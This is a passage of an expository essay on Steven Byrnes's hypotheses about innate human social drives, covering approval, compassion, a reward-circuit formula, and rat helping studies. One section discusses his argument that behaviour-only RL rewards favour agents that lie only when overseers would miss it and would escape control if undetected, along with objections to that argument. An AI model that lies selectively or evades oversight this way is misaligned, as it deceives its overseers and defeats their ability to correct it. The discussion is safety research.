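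He sketches a similar account of young children's fear of strangers. A fixed circuit detects an adult and produces fear by default. If the stranger stays, plays and does nothing bad, the fear eventually gives way to relaxation, and the child's predictors learn to predict relaxation around this adult. The next time, the fixed circuit follows that prediction.

Both sketches solve a small grounding problem by getting a fixed circuit to respond to a learned pattern. They work because the mother or the stranger is visible while the predictor learns. Rita's opinion is never visible, so a detector for faces or adults can't provide a training signal that depends on whether she approves.

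The research on rodents concerns the circuits that produce social behaviour. The UCLA Health press release *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* (2026) reports a *Nature* study which found that caring for offspring and comforting distressed adults have common neural roots. Colin Wright, in the newsletter *Brain Lenses*, describes what appears to be the same work. When the researchers silenced neurons in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus that had been active during parenting, the mice became less likely to help an unrelated stressed adult. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that hypothalamic circuits signal an animal's social state to dopamine areas much as they signal hunger or thirst. It adds that hunger also changes social and parenting behaviour, so these drives interact.

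This supports the claim that innate circuits underlie some social behaviour, at least in mice. It leaves the grounding problem open, because silencing a circuit that helps produce comforting doesn't show how the circuit detects another mouse's distress. A mouse might detect distress from smells and squeaks alone.

### Is the wish to be liked innate?

Byrnes thinks the drive to feel liked is innate in humans, for several reasons. People who are liked get more help and deference, so evolution would tend to favour the drive. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He believes the desire exists in every culture but seems nearly absent in some psychopaths. He thinks such variation is more typical of innate drives, such as hunger, than of learned strategies, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails. He would also be much more pleased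 to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career.

In *Innateness in Mind*, a philosophical survey of the subject, Peter Carruthers relies on similar evidence for other traits: a likely evolutionary benefit, universality, and early appearance. He uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". One of his examples resembles the Tom Hanks case. People copy the clothes and mannerisms of those they admire, even when these have nothing to do with the admired person's success. He infers that the motive to imitate prestigious people is innate and not a strategy.

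Wanting approval even when it brings no benefit is weaker evidence of innateness than it seems, because learned values can also outlast the rewards that created them or extend beyond them, as with Byrnes's football fan. Someone who has often gained from prominent people's good opinion might value Tom Hanks's opinion out of habit. Variation between people is also little evidence of innateness, since people differ enormously in learned skills such as chess and cooking. Children's early craving for approval is better evidence, though it rests on Byrnes's expectation that parents will agree, not on an experiment.

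### Conditioning from smiles and warmth

A simpler theory would have no innate approval signal. The only innate social rewards would be those a sensor can detect, such as a smile, a soothing voice or a warm touch. A child whose parents smile as they say "well done" comes to value the words. School marks then predict the words, and years later a letter or an upvote has value because of its links to things that once came with smiles. The critic would learn all these values by ordinary TD learning, and no circuit would have to recognise approval.

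This theory can also explain the late compliment. Realising that an important person admires you could feel good only because you now expect better things from that person, just as the light that preceded the juice produced a TD error. The example doesn't rule out this explanation, though Byrnes treats the feeling as a reward in its own right.

He argues against such theories using the example of a spider. The genome can build a circuit that responds to a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider that is nearby and out of sight. If the innate signal came only from seeing the spider, a person who saw one and closed their eyes would soon learn that having their eyes closed was fine. They would feel some fear at first, because having their eyes closed near the spider resembles seeing it, but the critic would gradually learn the difference.

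Under the conditioning theory, praise should fade in the same way. Suppose written praise has gained a value of 0.8 from being paired with smiles, and letters from one distant admirer never lead to a smile or any other innate reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of these letters falls to 0.4 after the first, 0.2 after the second, and below 0.01 after the seventh. A defender of conditioning can reply that praise usually leads to other rewards in real life, since admirers issue invitations and friends hear about good reviews. The theories make different predictions about cases like upvotes on an anonymous account that the owner never mentions to anyone. The conditioning theory would have trouble explaining it if hundreds of those upvotes kept their appeal, but if the appeal wore off, Byrnes would have less reason to posit an innate signal that depends on learned concepts.

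### Innate concepts of other minds

Byrnes concedes that someone could reverse his argument. People evidently do react to one another's opinions, so if a brain that learns all its concepts from scratch could not, perhaps some concepts are innate.

Carruthers defends a view of this kind. He thinks a faculty for attributing mental states matures in the first few months of life without learning. It starts with a few basic concepts, perhaps SEE, INTEND, THINK and TELL, and with simple rules such as "whoever sees X thinks X". Learning then adds better rules and further concepts, such as being curious. If evolution placed THINK in the same part of every brain, a fixed circuit could connect to it directly.

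The evidence comes mostly from how long infants look. Researchers used to agree that children don't understand false beliefs until about age four, because younger children answer wrongly when asked where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to expect an adult to act on a false belief. Dozens of studies without spoken questions have since reported similar abilities, some in infants as young as six months. Several attempts at replication have failed, and Carruthers is confident that the specific 2005 results are not robust, but he still thinks the evidence as a whole favours an innate faculty. Other psychologists accept an early innate system but think it tracks what people see or know without representing their mental states as such.

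One experiment bears on TELL. An adult shows a preference for one of two objects and then can no longer reach them. She looks at a second adult and says "koba", a made-up word. If the second adult then hands her the object she didn't prefer, six-month-olds look longer, apparently in surprise, than they do when she only coughed. The infants seem to understand that speech can tell someone what the speaker wants. But infants can learn a lot about talking adults in six months, so the experiment doesn't show that this understanding is innate.

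Even if Carruthers is right, much of the grounding problem remains. A circuit connected to THINK would respond whenever anybody thought anything. To make Rita's remark sting, it would have to detect the thought's content, which involves learned ideas about politics, stupidity and Byrnes. An inborn concept of another person's approval would help far more, but Carruthers's tentative list doesn't include one.

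### Empathy as a by-product, and fewer circuits

Beren Millidge, who led the work on Reward Bases, has proposed that empathy needs no dedicated circuit. An agent has to learn which situations are bad for it, and it uses some of the same concepts to represent other people's situations. A predictor that has learned to respond to "my stomach is getting punched" will therefore respond, more weakly, to "his stomach is getting punched". On this view, evolution never had to solve the grounding problem for suffering, because empathy results from the generalisation of a learned reward model.

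Byrnes accepts that such responses arise but thinks further learning would train them away unless something maintained them. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the learning behind empathy is often too useful to lose. For example, a computer security specialist may need technical knowledge to realise that someone is about to be harmed, and unlearning that knowledge would cost the specialist a good salary. This is a reason to expect the concepts to survive, but less of a reason to expect their connection to distress to survive, since the brain could weaken that connection and keep the knowledge.

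The by-product theory also has trouble explaining unkind emotions. Generalisation from one's own case should make another person's pain feel bad and their happiness feel good. But in envy someone else's happiness feels bad, in schadenfreude a rival's suffering feels good, and an angry person can become angrier on noticing that the other person is calm. Something has to reverse the response depending on the relationship, and this is easier to explain if a separate circuit reacts to other people's feelings.

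Some of Byrnes's critics accept that empathy and anger are partly innate but think he posits too many circuits. They suspect that most human motivation comes from a general drive to gain information about the future and influence over it. Status is a form of influence that helps with nearly any goal, so an intelligent learner would come to seek it without an innate drive to do so, just as people quickly learn to value money. This would also explain why status takes such different forms across cultures.

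Byrnes replies that a general drive cannot fully explain status-seeking, and he doubts that one simple theory will cover all the social emotions. He thinks disgust, for example, has its own circuit in the brainstem and also affects how people react to each other. But he is open to the idea that two or three circuits account for the most important effects and hundreds of others add details. The number of circuits matters more for deciding how many critic heads to build than for the grounding argument, which needs only one innate social drive that depends on learned concepts. These critics describe such a drive when they say that the innate part of altruism relies on a learned understanding of other minds.

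### Did evolution install status as a goal?

The LessWrong post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution was much better at making people pursue status than at making them pursue inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, both directly and through relatives. Writers on AI often cite evolution as an optimiser that failed to give its products the intended goal, because natural selection favours genetic fitness but people don't generally aim at it, and many use contraception. People do recognise status, whether it takes the form of money, technical skill or military success, and they pursue it through careers that last decades and have no counterpart in the ancestral environment.

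In a later comment, the author contrasts the pursuit of status with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men respond to visible features that were once signs of fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. No similar set of visible features explains the pursuit of status. People even seek prestige on forums where they never see each other's faces. The author concludes that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept into a goal that people plan towards. This would be encouraging for AI designers, who would like to do the same with concepts such as honesty.

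Byrnes thinks evolution installed feelings and people learn the rest. In the central case of his *Approval Reward*, the reward from another person's good opinion, a friend or idol has a positive feeling while thinking about or interacting with the person who receives the reward. He thinks this begins with people who are physically present and then generalises to similar situations, including online ones. The person receiving the reward doesn't need a concept of status. For example, Bob may want to sit at the popular table at lunchtime and dream of being a film star in the evening because the same circuit makes both futures attractive, even though no idea in his mind connects them. The post replies to Byrnes that people steer towards prestige so reliably, in such varied circumstances, that an implicit concept linked to planning seems more likely.

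Part of this dispute may be about words. A footnote in the post raises the question of whether evolution's success is an illusion, created by defining the target after seeing the result. Another commenter extends this idea, saying that genes made humans seek various things and people then called those things "human status". This commenter had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some primates and felt no new desire for grooming. There may also be more than one target. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, distinguishes dominance, which comes from aggression and intimidation, from prestige, which comes from competence or from benefiting others. Byrnes draws a related distinction between a drive to feel liked or admired and a drive to feel feared.

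The two positions make different predictions in at least one case. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions, which could make users feel admired without improving their standing with anyone. People who understood this should lose interest if evolution had installed status itself as the goal, but many might not if it installed a feeling and a learning process. This matters for a critic head because one labelled "status" might instead be predicting the feeling of being admired, which a flatterer could supply.

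### Rewards that see only behaviour

AI designers, unlike evolution, can train a classifier on labelled examples so that a reward function recognises praise, insults and many falsehoods in text. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the language model's output. This solves part of the grounding problem, because the classifier has learned concepts of its own.

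But a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, and an agent's beliefs are in its own unlabelled world model. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), also by Byrnes, bases an argument about safety on this kind of limitation. He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Almost all the reward functions in AI research are behaviourist, including those based on human feedback. Rewards for curiosity are an exception, and he thinks human social drives are too, since they depend on what a person is thinking, as with the late compliment.

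A behaviourist reward cannot distinguish "do not lie" from "do not get caught lying". Suppose that an agent has 100 opportunities to gain 1 unit of reward by lying, and that its overseers would catch 95 of the lies, each for a net loss of 10 units. An agent that never lies gets 0, one that always lies gets 5 − 950 = −945, and one that lies only in the five cases the overseers would miss gets 5. If the overseers improved and could catch 99 of the lies, the selective liar would still get 1 unit more than the honest agent. If they could catch every lie, the selective liar would never lie, so both agents would receive the same reward and training would not favour honesty.

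Byrnes concludes that a capable agent trained this way will come to like getting away with things, and would copy itself onto the internet to gather power if it were confident it wouldn't be caught. He is concerned with agents whose abilities come from powerful reinforcement learning, and he thinks language models trained with human feedback don't fall into that group.

Byrnes argues that this can't be prevented by setting traps, which offer the agent apparently safe chances to misbehave and penalise it for taking them. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the man will still leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting freedom. However, the comparison assumes some of what it is meant to prove, since the prisoner wanted freedom before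 anyone punished him. Byrnes's claim about AI also requires that training itself make the agent want to break rules when it can do so undetected. He thinks it will, because some violations will go unnoticed and bring reward.

A LessWrong commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* objected that the overseers need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In the example above, an agent that can't tell which five lies would go unnoticed can't adopt the selective policy, and it loses 9.45 on average by lying at random. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumes the misbehaving AI has perfect abilities but any AI helping the overseers has flaws.

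Byrnes replied that his claim is about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of escaping detection, not whether it will ever be sure. A small child who enjoys climbing hills may sincerely want to go to space, and that desire is hard to remove even though the trip is easy to prevent. After the discussion, he revised the post to grant that AI assistants might keep an agent of similar ability from drifting too far towards scheming. The objection therefore succeeds against the stronger claim that behaviourist rewards must lead to disaster. It is less effective against the claim that they leave the agent's motives undetermined, which is the relevant claim for reading motives from a critic head.

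Another commenter asked whether the same argument applies to any imperfect reward that depends on the agent's internal state. If such a reward relies on an internal sign of sincerity, training could favour agents that produce the sign without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, and said that the argument clearly applies to some non-behaviourist rewards, such as curiosity. He thinks human social drives avoid the problem to some extent, since many people are honest when nobody is watching, but he says the main weakness of his post is that it doesn't explain in detail how they do so.

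## A proposed circuit for compassion, approval and status

A fixed circuit cannot identify which learned pattern represents Rita's contempt, but it can detect whether the agent is pleased, tense or in pain, because the Steering Subsystem tracks those states itself. Byrnes bases his account of social drives on this. A predictor could learn which concepts in the world model accompany the agent's own feelings. If some of the same concepts become active when the agent thinks about somebody else, the predictor's output will carry information about that person's feelings in a form that innate circuitry can use.

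Byrnes posted the hypothesis in 2024. In May 2026 he rewrote its central steps to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking, and released the current version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a 26-page preprint. He is less confident in the later steps of the argument. He considers the innate detectors and short-term predictors solid, and feels "pretty good" about the steps that use attention to read another person's feelings. He considers his account of how these parts produce particular social drives much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

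### Detecting another person

Nearly all animals treat members of their own species (conspecifics) differently from everything else, for example by mating with them, fighting them, raising them or huddling with them. Byrnes infers from this that nearly all animals have innate detectors for the sight, sound, smell or touch of a conspecific. In his model, these detectors all trigger one innate signal, the *conspecific flag*, which indicates that the agent is thinking of a conspecific. A short-term predictor then learns to raise the flag in response to learned concepts, so a letter from a friend can raise it even when nobody else is in the room.

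In April 2026 Byrnes renamed this signal the "social attention reflex" to stress its similarity to the startle reflex. Both are fast and involuntary, and both shift a person's attention. He suggests that the social attention reflex might fire once a second or more often during a conversation.

### Turning attention away from one's own body

*Interoception* is the brain's sense of the state of its own body. Byrnes counts pain, temperature and gentle touch as part of it. The cortex learns concepts for patterns in these signals, such as feeling tense. These concepts are unlabelled, like the rest of the world model.

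Attention determines what these concepts have to fit. In Byrnes's example, someone looking at a swamp can picture Taylor Swift's new dress, and some of the visual concepts in their cortex then fit the imagined dress instead of the input from their eyes. If a spider scurries past, an innate reflex turns their head and forces their attention back to what they are seeing. An itchy insect bite similarly pulls attention to the body.

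The conspecific flag would do the reverse, briefly cutting the feeling concepts off from the body's current state while another reflex turns the rest of the cortex towards the other person. The feeling concepts would then settle on whatever best fits the thought of that person.

Byrnes's hypothesis implies that people briefly lose touch with their own feelings during a conversation. Most people would say this never happens to them, but Byrnes argues that gaps lasting a fraction of a second are very hard to notice, and cites experiments in which people miss large changes in a scene they believe they are watching. Introspection therefore can't easily refute the hypothesis, but it can't support it either.

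### A predictor trained on one's own feelings

The 2026 revision introduces a kind of short-term predictor called the *interoceptive concept finder*. Its input is the set of feeling concepts in the cortex, and its training signal is the actual state of the body, such as physiological arousal (how alert or agitated the body is). It learns only while the person is attending to their own body, since at other times the active concepts may describe somebody else's feelings. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

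In a reply to a reader, he goes through the case of a smile:

1. A child feels pleasure and notices that it is smiling. Its world model links the concept of smiling to the concept of pleasure.
2. While the child attends to its own feelings, the predictor learns that the pleasure concept goes with the innate pleasure signal.
3. The child sees Zoe smile. The conspecific flag goes up and disconnects the feeling concepts from the child's own body, so the smile concept can weakly activate the pleasure concept.
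4. The predictor responds to the pleasure concept as it always has, though this time the pleasure is Zoe's.

A gate then passes on the predictor's output only while the flag is on, as a signal that the other person seems pleased. Without the gate, fixed circuits could not distinguish this output from an ordinary signal about the child's own state.

Byrnes calls steps 3 and 4 a *transient empathetic simulation*, but thinks even this name may overstate what happens. The child only needs a learned association between Zoe, as she looks right now, and the concept of pleasure, without having to take Zoe's perspective or feel what she feels.

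The brain may have more than one predictor for the same signal. The original version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a tyrannical boss, Zoe. A predictor whose context is sights and sounds learns that conversations with Zoe are stressful and raises the employee's arousal as she approaches. The interoceptive concept finder ignores that pattern but responds if Zoe herself seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive "this is stressful for me" and "she is stressed" as separate signals.

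This mechanism detects only feelings. Someone can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but their Steering Subsystem has no built-in use for the idea of a saxophone, as it does for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. If Byrnes is right, no innate social drive reacts directly to what another person sees or believes. Rita's remark would hurt because the listener's world model attributes displeasure to her, and the content of her opinion would matter only through that displeasure.

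One reader doubted that the overlap in step 3 exists. The reader argued that being happy is so unlike thinking "I am happy" that the thought "she is happy" might resemble only the thought "I am happy", not the feeling. The reader instead proposed innate detectors for facial expressions and tone of voice. Byrnes answered that people learn to link their own feelings to outward signs, and can then use that link in reverse, from signs to feelings. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That counts against a theory based only on faces, but innate responses to voices would work for blind people too.

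### Whether attention selects the right thing

A critic raised a different objection, using fear as the example. When a spider appears in a dark basement, the cortex represents many things at once, including the spider, the corner, a companion and perhaps the feel of one's clothes, so a predictor that learned from that moment should associate fear with all of them. Byrnes first replied that attention shifts about ten times a second and that the spider draws it, so the person is thinking mostly about the spider when the learning happens.

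The critic then imagined a spider landing on an old exercise bike. The person would have to attend to the bike, but would hardly become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes conceded that his first reply had failed. He now accepts that the predictor learns something about the bike, but thinks the effect is usually too weak to notice.

Suppose one such scare adds 0.1 to the fear associated with each of four things: exercise bikes in general, this bike, this basement and dim light. If a person notices fear only above 0.3, they would notice the 0.4 produced by the original scene but not the 0.1 produced by another bike in a bright gym. Spiders on five different bikes in five different places would raise the fear of exercise bikes in general to 0.5, and uneventful encounters would lower it again.

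This fits everyday experience of fear fairly well, but it gives up the idea that attention picks out the cause precisely. The same imprecision could affect how the circuit reads other people's feelings, because the gate passes on whichever feeling concept is active while the flag is up. A patient who sees a cheerful dentist in a room full of drills may have the concept of pain active for reasons unrelated to the dentist, and the circuit would register the dentist as being in pain. Many meetings with cheerful dentists should weaken the error, but any single reading could still be wrong.

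### Friend or enemy, and how much it matters

Byrnes adds an innate *friend-or-enemy parameter* that determines how someone reacts to another person's apparent pleasure or distress. When it is positive, the other person seems to be on the same side, so their pleasure is rewarding and their distress is unpleasant. When it is negative, these reactions are reversed. The other person seems hateful if the parameter is mildly negative, and like someone to attack immediately if it is extremely negative.

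Arousal sets how strongly another person's feelings affect someone. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but dealings with the boss feel more important, so the boss's feelings have more effect. Byrnes means the brief jump in a person's own arousal when they recognise somebody, not any arousal they attribute to the other person. He thinks the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, controls this arousal and can raise and lower it within half a second.

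Byrnes presents this *compassion and spite circuit* in diagrams. A product captures the main idea, though it is a simplification:

R = C × P × F × A

R is the reward the circuit produces. C is 1 while the conspecific flag is up and 0 otherwise. P is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems. F is the friend-or-enemy parameter, and A is arousal, which is never negative. With invented numbers, four cases come out as follows:

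| Case | C | P | F | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is suffering | 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.5 | −0.32 |
| An enemy is suffering | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | +0.32 |
| An admired superior smiles | 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.9 | +0.36 |
| A neighbour smiles | 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.2 | +0.08 |

The suffering friend produces a negative reward, which gives the agent a reason to help. If help brings P up to 0, R also rises to 0, and the agent feels relief. Looking away would also raise R to 0, by bringing C to 0, so the circuit rewards avoidance as well. The suffering enemy has the same value of P but produces schadenfreude. The superior and the neighbour seem equally pleased and count equally as friends, so the superior's smile is worth more than four times as much only because of the difference in arousal.

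The product leaves out at least two things Byrnes believes. Very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which he calls being overwhelmed, so a large A doesn't always magnify a good event. He also expects F to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one for friend and one for enemy, much as the hypothalamus has separate groups for hunger and fullness.

He has only a partial account of how the brain sets F. One guess is that it moves towards "friend" whenever thinking about somebody coincides with positive valence. People can acquire positive valence for reasons unrelated to friendship, such as giving food to someone hungry, so this guess isn't circular.

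*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, November 2025) describes another influence. People learn that those who are upset by their troubles are good to have around, and that those who remain unmoved may be dangerous. The best evidence comes from watching how someone behaves towards a person in trouble. If Alice deals with a suffering Bob in a relaxed, businesslike way and then leaves, Bob's friends start to see her as an enemy. If she had been abroad, they would have learned nothing about her. Byrnes uses this to explain why people often blame someone who gives a little help more than someone who gives none. The explanation is plausible, but it would work equally well with any other mechanism for telling friends from enemies, so it is little evidence for this one.

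### Why the same circuit would make people want to be liked

The product has no term for what the other person is pleased about. A drive to be liked would seem to need that information, because it concerns other people's feelings towards oneself. Byrnes thinks the drive emerges anyway, because the circuit is most active when the other person is attending to the agent.

Eye contact is the clearest case, because someone who makes it is almost certainly thinking about the person they are looking at, while someone heard in the next room may not know that the listener exists. The same applies to someone who turns to face the agent, even in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". These are also the moments that most reliably raise the conspecific flag and increase arousal. Byrnes points out that people's brains already react to loud, high or nearby sounds, and Zoe has learned that she can use these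 reactions to get someone's attention. The connection therefore need not depend on an innate understanding of greetings.

Suppose the flag goes up 100 times in a day, and P and F are the same each time. On 60 occasions the other person is attending to the agent, and A averages 0.8. On the other 40 the other person is busy with something else, and A averages 0.2. The first group contributes 60 × 0.8 = 48 units of reward and the second 40 × 0.2 = 8, so about 86% of the day's reward comes while the other person is attending to the agent. The critic will therefore learn mainly that it is good when people are pleased *with the agent*.

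On this account, approval is a regularity in the agent's experience that the innate signal does not detect. If a friend looks up still laughing at something on her phone, the circuit will respond much as if the agent had amused her. The agent would have to rely on its world model and on what the critic learns to distinguish a friend who is pleased with it from one who is pleased for some other reason.

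The account also allows compassion and the wish to be liked to vary separately, even though one circuit produces both. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. She would care more about approval than about other people's welfare. He proposes the reverse for many autistic people. They may respond readily to someone in the distance but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. They would then have a weak drive to be liked and fairly typical compassion. If someone was looking at such a person on only 10 of the day's 100 occasions, with an arousal of 0.8, and not on the other 90, with an arousal of 0.5, the share of reward linked to approval would fall to 15%.

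Byrnes also guesses that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, are driven more by status, relative to compassion, than other people are, but he says he hasn't checked. This is one of the few predictions in the proposal that a psychologist could test without identifying the neurons involved.

He used to think that Zoe's approval is rewarding to the extent that one admires her. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Admiration is one of several things that raise the stakes, and physical size may be another, since a tall person could win a fight. As evidence, he mentions his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a visiting four-year-old idolised him. The newer theory also better explains why a boss's praise matters to someone who likes the boss only mildly.

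The proposed circuit is harder to reconcile with how people react to a boss they hate. F is then negative, so the product implies that her smile should feel bad, yet praise from a feared tyrant can be very welcome. A defender could say that the employee is relieved to be safe for the moment, which would be a reward from a different source.

### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about the agent:

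| | The other is thinking about something else | The other is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

*Sympathy Reward* makes a person want friends to be happy. *Approval Reward* makes a person want friends to be pleased with them, to admire them, and to credit them with helping. *Schadenfreude Reward* makes it pleasant to learn of an enemy's misfortune. *Provocation Reward* makes a person want to pick fights, because an enemy who feels displeased while thinking about that person produces a positive R at high arousal. Byrnes usually says "friends and idols" where the table has "friend", to cover people who count as friends and also cause high arousal.

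The four names are labels for clusters that Byrnes finds by imagining a list of every occasion on which the drive fires in someone's life. On this hypothesis, the brain has one innate signal. A critic head that predicted this signal would mix sympathy with approval and spite with provocation. Programmers who wanted separate heads would need some way to sort the occasions, such as an estimate of whether the other person is thinking about the agent.

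The categories are useful because they can favour different actions. Sympathy Reward alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, if a magically effective one existed. Approval Reward discourages this, and Byrnes thinks it is usually stronger. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people often feel better than normal after relieving someone's suffering. As in the first case in the table of numbers, removing a friend's distress only brings R back to 0, so feeling good requires a further reward, which the friend's gratitude could provide.

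Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit might explain compassion, blame-avoidance and much of status-seeking, but he says there was no reason to expect this. He proposes separate circuits for play, love, loneliness and the desire for company.

A commenter on *Social drives 1* objected that people report guilt over wrongs they are confident nobody will discover, and sometimes punish themselves when they can't make amends. These reactions look more like a penalty for breaking a norm than a response to being disliked. Byrnes's model offers a partial answer, because its predictors allow the mere thought of someone's disapproval to trigger the reward signal. It is unclear whether that is enough to explain deliberate self-punishment.

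The commenter also noted that compassion doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. This seems less of a problem, because the circuit reads the feeling that fits the current thought and has no term for how many people share it, so it would produce roughly this weak response to numbers.

### The drive to be feared

The same parts can produce a different drive if the predictor detects fear instead of pleasure. Rats sometimes roll onto their backs when another rat threatens them, and Byrnes supposes that some signal in the Steering Subsystem causes both this submission and the tendency to flee. A predictor trained on one's own fear or submission could detect it in somebody else. After passing through the gate, its output would combine with arousal to produce a reward. The evolutionary advantage is that an animal others submit to gets food and mates without having to fight.

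Byrnes noticed a flaw in this circuit. If a bully threatens two friends and one of them submits, the friend observing this would detect submission and feel rewarded, even though both are victims. He suggests that the circuit might switch off when the observer is also afraid, and asks readers for other cases where it would go wrong.

The two drives correspond to the distinction between prestige and dominance that Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe. Byrnes thinks the drive to be liked makes people seek prestige for its own sake, and the drive to be feared makes them seek dominance for its own sake. His earlier post *Social status part 2/2* connects both to who gets their way when two people want different things. In a dominance interaction, Alice and Beth both want to lead, and Beth gives way because she is afraid of offending Alice. In a prestige interaction, Beth wants Alice to lead because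 she admires her. For example, a teenage fan who meets a pop star will want to go to whichever bar the star suggests, just because the star suggested it.

Byrnes doubts that there is also an innate drive to lead, because people would learn to want to lead anyway, as with other forms of influence. He compares this with keeping away from cliffs, which people do partly because they know falling would hurt and partly because of an innate fear of heights. Observing the behaviour doesn't show how much each contributes.

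He is equally sceptical of Carruthers's claim that people have an innate drive to imitate successful people. He thinks liking spreads from an admired person to whatever the world model associates with them, including their clothes and opinions, and that dislike spreads in the same way. A thirteen-year-old who despises a classmate may reject the background colour she chose for a presentation, and even start to walk differently from her.

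### Rats that help other rats

The strongest evidence that other mammals have something like this circuit comes from experiments in which rats help one another. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat.

Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, used a related design with a double T-maze. An actor rat could choose food for itself alone, or the same food for itself plus food for a partner in the next compartment. The actors chose food for both more often than chance, and more often with a live partner than with a toy. Extra food also arrived for the toy, so the sight or smell of more food cannot explain the difference.

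Some rats may have chosen the option that fed both animals because they wanted company. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues describe the two options as differing only in what the partner received. But according to the review *Exploring rodent prosociality*, the option that fed both rats also let the choosing rat eat near another rat, separated by a perforated wall.

The other experiment that Byrnes relies on tests whether rats help selectively. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) placed a free rat near a trapped rat whose restrainer it could open. Rats released strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, but did not release strangers of another strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they also released strangers of that strain. Rats fostered from birth by another strain, with no exposure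 to their own, helped strangers of the foster strain as adults.

This pattern resembles a friend-or-enemy parameter that is learned from experience and generalises from one individual to others that look or smell similar. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which reported differences in helping. Age may also matter. In one experiment the review describes, adolescent rats shared as much with outsiders as with their own group, whereas adults favoured their own.

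The results show that rats help selectively, but not that they read each other's feelings. Byrnes concedes that a transient empathetic simulation isn't needed to explain either of the studies he cites. Rats might squeak in a particular way when happy, and an innate circuit might reward the sound. In that case a fixed detector would be enough to explain the helping, and the selectivity could come from learning whose squeaks matter.

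A rat may also open the restrainer out of self-interest, because it wants company whatever the trapped rat feels. Earlier researchers found that a rat would free another even when this gave the freed rat access to food, and interpreted the behaviour as altruism. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) offered rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat, varying the number of pellets and how much food the rats got outside the sessions. The rats worked consistently for both food and company, but the experiment did not find altruistic sharing. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) argues that researchers need more evidence linking this behaviour to empathy before they can use it to test for empathy.

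The evidence also covers only the compassion half of the circuit. Rats threaten and attack each other, but Byrnes found no experiment showing whether a rat will learn a new behaviour to harm a rat it dislikes. He allows that rodents may have a circuit for compassion but none for spite. Evidence of learned, goal-directed spite would be especially useful, because a simple reward for happy squeaks would not produce it.

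### Finding the neurons

Nobody has located the key parts of the circuit. Byrnes's first guess for the conspecific flag was the medial preoptic area, which also contains the neurons that affect whether mice comfort each other. He has since renamed the flag a reflex and thinks the lateral hypothalamus might fit better, but he calls this a guess too. He thinks the friend-or-enemy neurons are "probably" somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. For the interoceptive concept finder, he lists five candidate regions, including the insula and the cingulate cortex, and says he really doesn't know.

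*Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests how to look for the circuit. Experimenters could start from an innate detector for members of the same species, such as a face detector in the brainstem, trace where its neurons send their signals, and study each destination. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make this much easier, and Byrnes thinks one is possible within years.

A cell group that responded to the sight, sound and smell of other mice would be a good candidate for the flag. Confirming the rest of the hypothesis would be harder, because experimenters would have to find neurons that track a feeling in the animal's own body most of the time but track another animal's apparent feeling for a fraction of a second after the flag turns on.

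## Training signals computed from the agent's own concepts

If Byrnes's circuit exists, Rita's smile rewards the listener only because he has already learned which feelings go with smiles. The signal that trains an approval head therefore comes partly from the agent's own earlier learning. As a result, "ground truth" could mean a fact about Rita, the innate signal, or the value that the head learns to match.

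### The fact, the signal and the label

With sugar, the ambiguity rarely matters. The relevant fact is the presence of sugar on the tongue, and the innate signal is the response of the taste receptors and the brainstem relay behind them. An artificial sweetener can separate the two by triggering the signal without sugar. The agent's beliefs can't separate them, so a person who mistakes a spoonful of salt for sugar will still taste salt.

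With approval, the agent's beliefs help to produce the signal:

| | Sugar | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Sugar is on the tongue | Rita thinks well of the agent |
| What makes the innate signal fire | Taste receptors respond | The agent's concepts represent Rita as pleased |
| What can separate the fact from the signal | A sweetener | A polite lie, a misread face, or any other mistake about Rita |

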